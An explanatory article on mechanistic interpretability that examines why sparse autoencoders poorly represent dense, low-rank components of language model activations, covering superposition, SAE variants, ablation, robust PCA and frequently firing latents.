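# Dense low-rank components of language model activations that sparse dictionaries represent poorly

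## What does a sparse dictionary do to a language model's activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds a language model's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, use SAEs to look for units of meaning in models such as GPT-4 and Gemma 2. Several studies report that part of each activation, the dense component, is poorly described as a sum of a few dictionary directions. This component lies in a small number of directions, accounts for much of the variance, and is present on a large share of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

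### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding and then passes through a stack of layers: attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own output back, so that the vector after layer $\ell$ is simply a sum:

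$$x_\ell = x_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_\ell$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding and $\Delta_i$ is the output of layer $i$. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. Each layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. If we ignore normalisation, as Elhage and colleagues do, the individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates.

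After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's row of the matrix is a direction in the residual stream, and its logit measures how far the vector extends in that direction. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Neither the layers nor the unembedding matrix receive the raw vector, however. Many recent models first apply RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a simpler form of the older LayerNorm. It divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all $n$ coordinates and multiplies by a learned gain $g_i$:

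$$\bar{x}_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2}$$

Doubling the whole vector also doubles its RMS, so the normalized output stays the same, but changing one part of the vector changes all of the output. For example, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has an RMS of 1. Raising the first coordinate to 7 raises the RMS to about 3.6, so the other three coordinates come out at about 0.28 instead of 1, although no layer has written to them. A large component in one direction can therefore affect the model's output just by shrinking the other components.

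### Superposition

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, has 512 dimensions, and a language model presumably keeps track of many more properties of text than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that models represent such properties, or features, along directions that outnumber the dimensions and therefore overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, which compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to recover it:

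$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. When each feature was active only rarely, the trained networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which caused some interference between the features.

Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, a measurement along each of the other two directions gives −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If two are active at strength 1, each of them measures 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are, the vectors cancel and nothing is left. Sharing dimensions therefore causes little interference between features that seldom occur together, but severe interference between features that are on most of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly predicts that dense or important features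 tend to get cleaner directions while rare ones share, though it presents its diagram of these regimes as a conceptual map, not a theorem about every layer of every model.

Sparse dictionaries rest on the assumption that real activations have this structure. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write it as

$$x = \sum_j a_j\, g_j$$

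where the $g_j$ are unknown feature directions and, on any one token, almost all of the strengths $a_j$ are zero. The task is to recover the directions from many samples of $x$ alone. Note that the assumption need not hold for the whole activation. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who published *Gemma Scope*, a suite of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, claim only that the evidence suggests it for "a significant fraction" of activations. The dense component, if it exists, belongs to the remainder.

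### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its encoder computes a strength for each hidden unit, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The units are called latents, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. There are many more latents than activation dimensions, with about 16,000 to a million latents in Gemma Scope. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ makes most entries of $f(x)$ zero and lets none be negative. A latent is active, or fires, on a token when its entry is above zero. The bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ adds the same vector on every token, so the latents only need to represent the part of the activation that varies.

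Training adjusts the weights on a large body of text so as to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of latents, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Some designs add an auxiliary term to reactivate latents that have stopped firing.

The designs in use differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues used a plain ReLU with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent strengths. Because this penalty increases with the strength of each active latent, and not only with the number of active latents, it pushes strengths below their proper values.

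- JumpReLU SAEs, the design of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a learned threshold, set anything below it to zero, and charge a fixed price for each latent that remains.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest strengths on every token and drop the penalty term.
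- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that some tokens get more latents than others. In use, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it; the limit on active latents itself usually comes from BatchTopK.

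BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues saw one active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The basic design of sparse autoencoders has changed little since. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers Alibaba's Qwen3 models, still uses JumpReLU with the same equations.

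### Judging a reconstruction

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. L0 equals the sum of the latents' firing rates, so a latent that fires on 40% of tokens contributes 0.4 to it.

For fidelity, the simplest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

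where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always returns the mean scores 1. This number involves only the activations. It gives no indication of whether the missing part matters to the model.

A second test measures how much the SAE's reconstruction error harms the model's predictions. One runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and lets the later layers continue from there. One then measures the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The harm is the increase in cross-entropy over the unmodified model, sometimes called the delta loss.

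A dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately does not always preserve the model's predictions better. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, but preserved the predictions better only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents. On Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that a higher L0 hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. A small error in one direction can evidently harm predictions more than a large error in another, so a component's variance does not establish its importance.

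### Principal components and ablation

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations vary most (PC1), then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Suppose activations had only two coordinates and four tokens gave the points (4, 2), (2, 4), (−4, −2) and (−2, −4). Each coordinate has a variance of 10, but the variance is 18 along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and only 2 along the perpendicular direction (1, −1). PC1 is therefore the direction (1, 1). It accounts for 90% of the variance, so a reconstruction from PC1 alone has an FVU of 0.1.

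In this example, both components are nonzero on every token, so the description is dense and uses two directions. A dictionary with four latents, one pointing at each of the four points, would describe the same data exactly with one active latent per token. The variance is not enough to determine which description matches what the model computes. The same ambiguity applies to real residual streams, where a few leading components account for a large share of the variance.

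Cunningham and colleagues compared dictionary directions with principal components in Pythia-410M, using sentences in which the model must name the person who receives an object. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with one name changed, then transferred parts of the activation from the second run to the first to bring the first output closer to the second. Transfers along dictionary directions reached the same closeness in fewer steps than transfers along principal components. This is good evidence for sparse structure in that task, but it does not exclude a dense remainder. A separate comparison on the residual stream tested how easily a language model could explain the directions, and there the dictionary's advantage was minimal by the final layer.

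To find out whether a component matters, researchers remove it and watch the output. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the component. Zero ablation deletes everything in those directions, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset:

$$x_{\mathrm{zero}} = x - UU^\top x, \qquad x_{\mathrm{mean}} = x - UU^\top (x - \bar{x})$$

The choice between mean ablation and zero ablation matters most when a component's average is far from zero. If a component ranges from 90 to 110 with a mean of 100, mean ablation changes it by at most 10, but zero ablation changes it by about 100, to a value that never occurs in normal operation. In a model with RMSNorm, zeroing the component also scales up the rest of the vector. A large effect from zero ablation may therefore be due as much to the unusual vector as to the lost information.

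The same problem affects scores that use zero ablation as their baseline. Many studies measure how much a model's loss rises when an activation is set to zero, then report the share of that rise that an SAE's reconstruction eliminates. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on this measure. But with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

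### Latents that fire often

Most latents in a trained SAE stay off on nearly all tokens, as expected from a training objective that limits how many latents may be active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports that others fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, and defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10%.

In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents (under 80) were active on more than 10% of tokens, and almost none were in the sparsest SAEs. These dense latents still make up a disproportionate share of the active latents, since 75 of them would supply at least 7.5 of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token. When Lieberum and colleagues widened their SAEs from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, most latents fired less often, but a cluster that fired extremely often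 remained. Researchers have disagreed about whether training or the model itself causes this cluster.

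## What would make part of an activation dense, low-rank and hard to decompose sparsely?

One possible cause of frequently firing latents is that activations contain something that a sparse sum describes badly. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, propose that activations include a low-rank, dense component that matters to the model's computation and does not suit a sparse description. For a single activation, the hypothesis reads

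$$x = Uz + Df + b + \varepsilon$$

The dense component is $Uz$. The matrix $U$ has $r$ columns, which can be perpendicular unit vectors, and $r$ is small compared with the dimension of $x$. The vector $z$ holds $r$ signed coordinates that vary on most tokens. $D$, $f$ and $b$ are the dictionary, latent strengths and bias of an SAE, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The average of $z$ can be zero because $b$ absorbs any constant offset. An ordinary SAE has no $Uz$ term, so its latents must represent the dense component, or it becomes part of the error.

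*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) starts from a similar equation, with a sparse sum of features plus a dense term, but assumes that no low-dimensional subspace contains the dense term. The term might be Gaussian noise or features that the model does not represent linearly. An SAE with a limited number of active latents cannot learn a dense term that spreads over thousands of directions, so the term ends up in the reconstruction error. If the term occupies only a few directions, the SAE can learn it, but only by using latents that fire on much of the text, which makes dense latents a symptom of a low-rank dense term.

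### Four properties that can come apart

The hypothesis combines low rank, high variance, frequent activity and causal importance. A component can have any one of these without the others.

Low rank is common, since every latent contributes a rank-one component, even a latent that fires only on the name of a rare mineral. A feature can also occupy a plane or a slightly larger subspace and still appear on few tokens.

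A direction that is rarely active can have more variance than one that is active on every token. Suppose the activation along one direction is 1,000 on one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest, which gives a variance of about 1,000. Along a second direction, every token has a value drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so the variance is only 100. Principal component analysis ranks the first direction above the second. A component that equals 50 on every token has no variance, and $b$ accounts for it.

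A direction's causal importance depends on how later layers use it. Layers whose weights are perpendicular to the direction respond to it only through normalisation, however much activations vary along it. Deng and colleagues learned a rank-24 component in Gemma 2 2B, and removing it raised the model's cross-entropy by a factor of 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components, which they describe as geometrically nearly identical to the learned component, raised it by a factor of 2.8.

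### The residual stream as a whole is not low-rank

The hypothesis concerns one component of the activation. It would be wrong as a description of the whole residual stream, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, showed by measuring effective rank. They collected 10 million activations of each type, subtracted the mean, and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the resulting matrix. Each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along one principal component. The effective rank is the exponential of an entropy:

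$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank is $n$ if all $n$ singular values are equal, and 1 if only one is above zero. Across layers, datasets and models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the residual stream and the MLP outputs had an effective rank of around 90% of their dimension. For the attention outputs it was only about 60%, largely because the matrix that projects them into the residual stream compresses them.

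Wang and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the model's predictions depend on. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they zeroed an activation, then restored its components in order of size. Recovering 99% of the loss took 96.9% of the dimensions in the residual stream and 39.1% in the attention output. The model therefore uses almost all of the stream's directions.

An effective rank near 90% is compatible with a strong low-rank component, because the measure gives a lot of weight to a long tail of small singular values. In the earlier two-coordinate example, with variances of 18 and 2 along the principal components, the effective rank is 1.75, or 88% of full, although PC1 accounts for 90% of the variance. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, if 24 directions have ten times the standard deviation of the rest, they carry 37% of the variance, yet the effective rank is still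 93% of full. Wang and colleagues also excluded activations whose norm was more than five standard deviations from the mean, so their figures omit the most extreme tokens.

Low rank on its own causes some SAE latents to be dead, meaning they never fire, but it does not fully explain why others fire too often. Wang and colleagues found more dead latents where the effective rank was lower, and suggest that randomly initialised latents point largely outside the subspace that the activations occupy. Initialising the latents inside that subspace and using a different optimiser cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents on attention outputs.

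### Twenty-four Gaussian coordinates

Suppose $z$ consists of 24 independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance. Latent strengths cannot be negative, so a coordinate that takes both signs needs two latents with opposite directions, one for each sign. (Sun and colleagues report such antipodal pairs among real dense latents.) The 24 coordinates therefore take up 48 latents. Each fires on half of all tokens, so about 24 fire on any given token. If the SAE has an L0 of 40, that leaves 16 active latents for everything else, such as the word itself, its grammatical role and the topic of the passage.

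Other arrangements do not reduce the number of active latents. With a large enough offset in the bias, a single latent could represent both signs of a coordinate, but it would then fire on nearly every token. More generally, no finite dictionary can reproduce $Uz$ exactly with fewer than 24 active latents. Any 23 directions span at most 23 dimensions, and a Gaussian vector with 24 coordinates has zero probability of lying in any of finitely many such subspaces.

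An approximate reconstruction is much cheaper. Suppose that the SAE keeps only the $k$ largest of the $r$ coordinates. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (2011) proves that, as the number of independent coordinates grows, the relative error of this procedure approaches a fixed function of the fraction kept, $\kappa = k/r$. For Gaussian coordinates, the share of the energy (the summed squares) that survives is

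$$\kappa + 2t\,\phi(t), \qquad \text{where } P(|Z| > t) = \kappa$$

Here $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $\phi$ is its density. With 8 of 24 coordinates, $\kappa$ is one third, $t$ is about 0.97, and the formula gives 82%. With so few coordinates, the true average is slightly lower, at about 80%. Four coordinates would keep a little over half of the energy, and twelve would keep a little over 90%. The many small coordinates contribute little because energy is a sum of squares.

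Resistance to sparse coding is therefore a matter of degree, since a third of the latents can capture four-fifths of the component's variance. Whether the missing fifth matters depends on how large the component is. If the component carries 40% of the variance in the activations, the missing fifth is 8% of the total, likely far more than most individual features contribute. For comparison, 24 coordinates that were each nonzero on 5% of tokens would need only 1.2 active latents on average for an exact reconstruction.

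How many latents an SAE activates for such a component depends on the component's variance. In a JumpReLU SAE, each active latent adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ to the loss. If the latent's direction is perpendicular to the others in use, activating it at strength $a$ lowers the squared error by $a^2$, which lowers the total loss when $a^2 > \lambda$. A Gaussian coordinate whose standard deviation is ten times $\sqrt{\lambda}$ exceeds this threshold on 92% of tokens, and each latent of its pair fires on 46%. With a standard deviation of half $\sqrt{\lambda}$, the coordinate exceeds the threshold on fewer than 5% of tokens, so neither latent would count as dense, and the variation left unrepresented would make the error somewhat larger.

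The latents could also be hard to interpret. Gaussian coordinates with equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation, so no set of 24 axes fits them better than another. An SAE could learn any of these sets, so there would be little reason to expect an individual latent to correspond to a property of the text. Real coordinates need not be Gaussian or equal in variance, and if they aren't, some axes may well fit better than others.

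### Variation over many directions

Sparse coding treats variation much more harshly when many directions share it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this in a deliberately simple model. They represent an activation as the sum of a stable cue, such as the recurring word "wait" in a chain of reasoning, and variation in how the reasoning is phrased:

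$$h = a\,v_1 + c\,g$$

The cue has strength $a$ along one direction $v_1$. The vector $g$ is Gaussian and spread evenly over $n$ other directions, with variance $1/n$ in each, so its total variance is 1 for any $n$. The dictionary contains $v_1$ and all $n$ other directions, all mutually perpendicular, so any loss must come from the sparsity penalty.

With perpendicular directions, the L1 objective splits into a separate problem for each coordinate. The best code moves each coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue therefore loses only $\lambda/2$. The other coordinates have a standard deviation of $c/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows while the threshold stays where it is, so that eventually almost all of them fall below it. Ma and colleagues show that the expected energy recovered from the spread-out part is at most

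$$c^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2c}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound is 31% of the energy for 24 directions and less than one part in a million for 400.

For the low-rank hypothesis, the important quantity is $u$. A component with few directions and high variance has a small $u$, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect suppression. A similar result for TopK coding limits the recovered share to

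$$\frac{K}{n}\,\big(2\log(2n) + 2\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of active latents. For $K = 8$ and $n = 24$ this comes to more than 300%, so it places no restriction at all on the example above, and it drops below 100% only when $n$ exceeds 100. The proof supports the picture in which high-dimensional variation disappears into the error, as Engels and colleagues assume. A low-rank component of high variance behaves more like the cue, in that the code retains it, although at the cost of many active latents.

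Ma and colleagues use the model to motivate their experiments on latents that appear to detect reasoning, and note that it leaves out SAE training. A trained dictionary would also have overlapping directions, which the proof excludes.

### Is the split into two parts unique?

Even if the equation at the start of this section holds, many choices of $U$, $z$, $D$ and $f$ may satisfy it. Rotating the columns of $U$ and adjusting $z$ to match leaves $Uz$ unchanged, so the data can at best determine the subspace but not the axes within it. More seriously, either $Uz$ or $Df$ may be able to represent the same part of the activation.

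Statisticians study a closely related problem called robust PCA. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) consider a matrix $M = L + S$, where $L$ has low rank and $S$ has few nonzero entries, and ask when one can recover both parts from $M$ alone. Sometimes this is impossible because a matrix can be both sparse and low-rank. For example, a matrix with a single 1 in its corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one, so it could belong to either part. Similarly, if the nonzero entries of $S$ are all in one column, $S$ also has low rank and one cannot distinguish the two parts.

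To exclude the first case, Candès and colleagues require incoherence, which means that the singular vectors of $L$ must spread over many coordinates. For an $n \times n$ matrix of rank $r$ whose left singular vectors form the columns of $U$, part of the condition is

$$\max_i \lVert U^\top e_i \rVert^2 \le \frac{\mu r}{n}$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th coordinate axis and a small $\mu$ means a good spread. The right singular vectors must satisfy the same inequality, and a third one limits the two sets jointly. To exclude the second case, they assume that the nonzero entries of $S$ sit at random positions. Under these conditions, one can recover both parts exactly, with probability close to 1, by solving

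$$\min_{L,\,S}\ \lVert L \rVert_* + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \lVert S \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to } L + S = M$$

The first norm is the sum of the singular values, which favours low rank, and the second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which favours sparsity. The rank of $L$ may be as large as a constant times $n/(\mu \log^2 n)$, and a constant fraction of the entries of $S$ may be nonzero. If every entry is noisy, the recovery is approximate, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Robust Principal Component Analysis and Its Variants* (2018) cites a bound on the total squared error proportional to the noise variance times the number of entries.

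Language model activations probably do not satisfy these conditions. Deng and colleagues identify their dense component partly with outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates of the residual stream that are typically much larger than the others. Incoherence fails most severely when a singular vector lies along one coordinate. For such a component of rank one, $\mu$ equals $n$, and the permitted rank falls to a constant divided by $\log^2 n$, which essentially rules out even a rank-one component.

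Robust PCA also assumes that $S$ is sparse in the coordinates themselves, whereas an SAE assumes sparsity in a dictionary. Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019), in *A Dictionary Based Generalization of Robust PCA*, analyse a case closer to the SAE's, a low-rank matrix plus a known dictionary times sparse coefficients. As in robust PCA, there are two cases where the parts cannot be recovered, when the low-rank part is itself sparse in the dictionary and when the dictionary part has low rank. Their recovery guarantee requires, among other conditions, that no dictionary direction lie largely inside the low-rank subspace.

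The guarantee also limits the total number of nonzero coefficients over $m$ samples to $m/(2r)$, even in the best case. With $r = 24$, that is one active latent for every 48 tokens, while an SAE with an L0 of 40 has about 1,900 times as many. This is a sufficient condition, so missing it does not prove that recovery fails, but the theorem does not guarantee recovery for the kind of dictionaries that researchers train on language models. It also does not account for the fact that an SAE must learn its dictionary.

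A unique split is easier to obtain for a single vector. *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding* (Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues, 2020) studies $y = Ax + Bu$ with a dense $x$ and a sparse $u$. If the active columns of $B$ are known, the split is unique when those columns are linearly independent and their span meets the column space of $A$ at an angle above zero. If they are unknown, the angle condition must also hold for every other set of the same size, and any $2s$ columns of $B$ must be linearly independent, where $s$ is the number of active columns. Randomly chosen directions in 4,096 dimensions would easily satisfy these conditions for 24 dense directions and 40 active latents.

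A trained dictionary is not random, however. If it has learned a direction in the column space of $U$, the angle is zero. For example, if $U$ is the single direction (1, 0) and the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (5, 3) can be split into a dense part $z = 5$ and latent strengths (0, 3), into $z = 0$ and strengths (5, 3), or into $z = 2$ and strengths (3, 3). An antipodal pair also breaks the independence condition, because one direction is the negative of the other.

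In such a case, the split depends on the training objective. An objective that penalises the latents but not the dense part gives the first answer. Tasissa and colleagues instead minimise the energy of the dense part plus the L1 norm of the sparse part, which for this example would give $z = 0.5$ and strengths (4.5, 3). All of these splits reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the size of a dense component depends partly on how a method penalises it. A split can still be meaningful. When Tasissa and colleagues trained an autoencoder with both parts on natural images, the dense part captured the low-frequency content and the sparse part captured the high-frequency content.

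An overcomplete dictionary can represent $Uz$ even if none of its directions lie in the subspace. It has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, and they normally span that space, so a combination of enough latents can reproduce any vector. Whether a component is hard to decompose sparsely therefore depends on the dictionary and on how many latents may be active.

### Principal components of purely sparse data

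As the earlier four-point example showed, leading principal components do not rule out a sparse description. Even data made only from sparse features can have a principal component that is dense by every measure computed from the activations alone.

Take 1,000 features, each active on 1% of tokens with strength 1 and independently of the others. Let their directions share a common part:

$$g_j = 0.5\,m + 0.866\,h_j$$

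where $m$ and all the $h_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Any two features then have a cosine similarity of 0.25, and about ten of them are active on an average token. Each active feature adds 0.5 along $m$, so the activation along $m$ is half the number of active features. It averages 5, has a standard deviation of about 1.6, and is nonzero on all but about one token in 23,000. PC1 is almost exactly $m$ and accounts for a quarter of the total variance. The variance along $m$ is more than 300 times the variance along any single $h_j$.

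This direction is rank-one, high-variance and always active, although the data was constructed without a dense feature. A sparse dictionary of the 1,000 directions $g_j$ reconstructs every activation exactly with about ten active latents. So does a dictionary of the $h_j$ combined with a dense coordinate along $m$, using the same number of latents and one extra number. A model that uses only the individual features could therefore have the same activations as one that uses the total along $m$, and the two would differ only in how their later layers use $m$.

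## Are frequently active latents a product of training or a property of the model?

Dense latents can arise in two ways. The model's activations may vary along a few directions on most tokens, so that any SAE that reconstructs them well needs frequently active latents. Alternatively, SAE training may produce dense latents even when the activations have an adequate sparse description. Sun and colleagues defend the first explanation, mainly with an experiment that removes these directions and checks whether dense latents still appear.

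### Removing the subspace and training again

They trained TopK SAEs on activations from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. They then took the dense latents from a trained SAE, zeroed the subspace those latents span in every activation, and trained a new SAE on the result. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents from the original SAE. They ran the procedure with SAEs of 16,384 latents and again with 32,768.

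At both sizes, the new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or the control, and Sun and colleagues describe the number as virtually zero. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned another set. A TopK SAE keeps $k$ latents active on every token, so the firing rates still had to add up to $k$ after the ablation, but the new SAE spread that total over sparse latents.

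Longer training does not remove dense latents. Their number leveled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps in every configuration. This rules out slow convergence as the cause, but not a flaw in the training objective, which would persist however long training lasted.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the work, compared SAEs with different random initialisations. The frequent latents spanned much the same subspace in each run, but the individual latents differed. The earlier example of 24 Gaussian coordinates behaves the same way. If real activations resemble it, the subspace is a property of the activations, while the particular latents depend partly on the training run.

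SAEs trained separately on different layers also learn similar directions for their dense latents. Sun and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces of latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens, and found one shared subspace in layers 0 to 4 and another in layers 10 to 22. For comparison, they took 100 random non-dense latents from each layer and found that their subspaces were nearly perpendicular across layers. This comparison is weak because two random samples of 100 from some 16,000 latents would rarely contain the same features even if the two dictionaries were identical.

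The retraining experiment covers one of the last layers, which have a different dense subspace from the middle layers and more dense latents. Its result may therefore not carry over to the middle of the model.

### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\Big(\mathrm{sim}\big(w_i^{\mathrm{enc}}, w_j^{\mathrm{enc}}\big)\cdot \mathrm{sim}\big(w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}, w_j^{\mathrm{dec}}\big)\Big)$$

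Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $w_i^{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the latent's row of encoder weights, and $w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction in the dictionary. If another latent is exactly opposite in both, the two similarities are −1 and the score is 1. If the encoder and decoder vectors are equally far from exactly opposite, a score of 0.9 means each is off by about 18 degrees. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked the signs and found scores near 1 only where both similarities were close to −1.

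Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the score rose with firing rate. The same trend appeared in a TopK SAE on GPT-2 and in a JumpReLU SAE on layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B.

As with the 24 Gaussian coordinates, such pairs arise because latent strengths cannot be negative. For a signed coordinate $z$, one latent supplies $\max(0, z)$ and its opposite supplies $\max(0, -z)$. At most one is active on any token, and the workshop version reports that paired latents never fire together. With a threshold, both can stay off when $z$ is close to zero, so the pair adds fewer active latents on average than a single latent that is always on.

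The pairs are good evidence that the activations vary in both directions along certain lines. However, the number of dense latents depends partly on the SAE's design, because an SAE whose latents could take positive or negative values would need only one latent per line. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a two-sided activation function that allows this for anticorrelated features.

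Another group of dense latents, in the Gemma Scope SAEs, lies close to the line spanned by the decoder bias. Such a latent rescales the constant offset that the bias adds. It could reflect real variation along the mean activation or compensate for a poorly fitted bias.

### Penalising frequent latents

*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats dense latents as a fault to remove and traces them to the sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the work that defends them. Let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires. The usual penalty is proportional to the sum of the $p_i$, so one latent that fires on 50% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that fire on 0.1% each. The objective therefore does not discourage a frequent latent that lowers the reconstruction error. The same is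 true of TopK, which fixes the sum directly.

Smith and colleagues added a term that is quadratic in the firing rate:

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\Big(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\Big)$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the firing rate above which the quadratic term dominates. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is 10% larger than the usual one for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, and six times as large for one that fires on 50%.

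They tested the penalty on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It largely eliminated high-frequency latents and hardly changed the rest of the frequency distribution. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but still compared favourably with TopK SAEs and the older Gated SAEs.

Smith and colleagues judged interpretability by having a language model explain each latent and then use that explanation to predict the latent's strength on new text. A plain average over latents showed no clear pattern. Dense latents are too few to affect that average much, so they also weighted each latent by its firing rate. SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to get higher weighted scores than those trained with the standard one. In every SAE, frequent latents scored lower than rare ones, as one would expect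 if many frequent latents were faults.

An SAE can do without dense latents with little loss in performance, but Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this makes them artefacts. They suggested that the penalty may just split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. Splitting a latent does lower the penalty. With $p_0 = 0.1$, one latent firing on 50% of tokens adds $3\lambda$ to the loss, while ten latents that each fire on a different 5% add $0.75\lambda$ in total. If all ten point the same way and respond to different kinds of text, L0 and the reconstruction stay the same. The frequency histogram would then show no dense latents, although the activations would still vary along that direction on half of all tokens. Smith and colleagues note that Gated SAEs may be splitting latents in this way too.

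### An L0 that does not match the data

Training can also go wrong when the number of active latents does not match the number of active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this with artificial data, where the true features are known. In its smallest example, five perpendicular features each fire on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each drifted towards the direction of the first, even though training began at the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, these latents drifted away from that direction.

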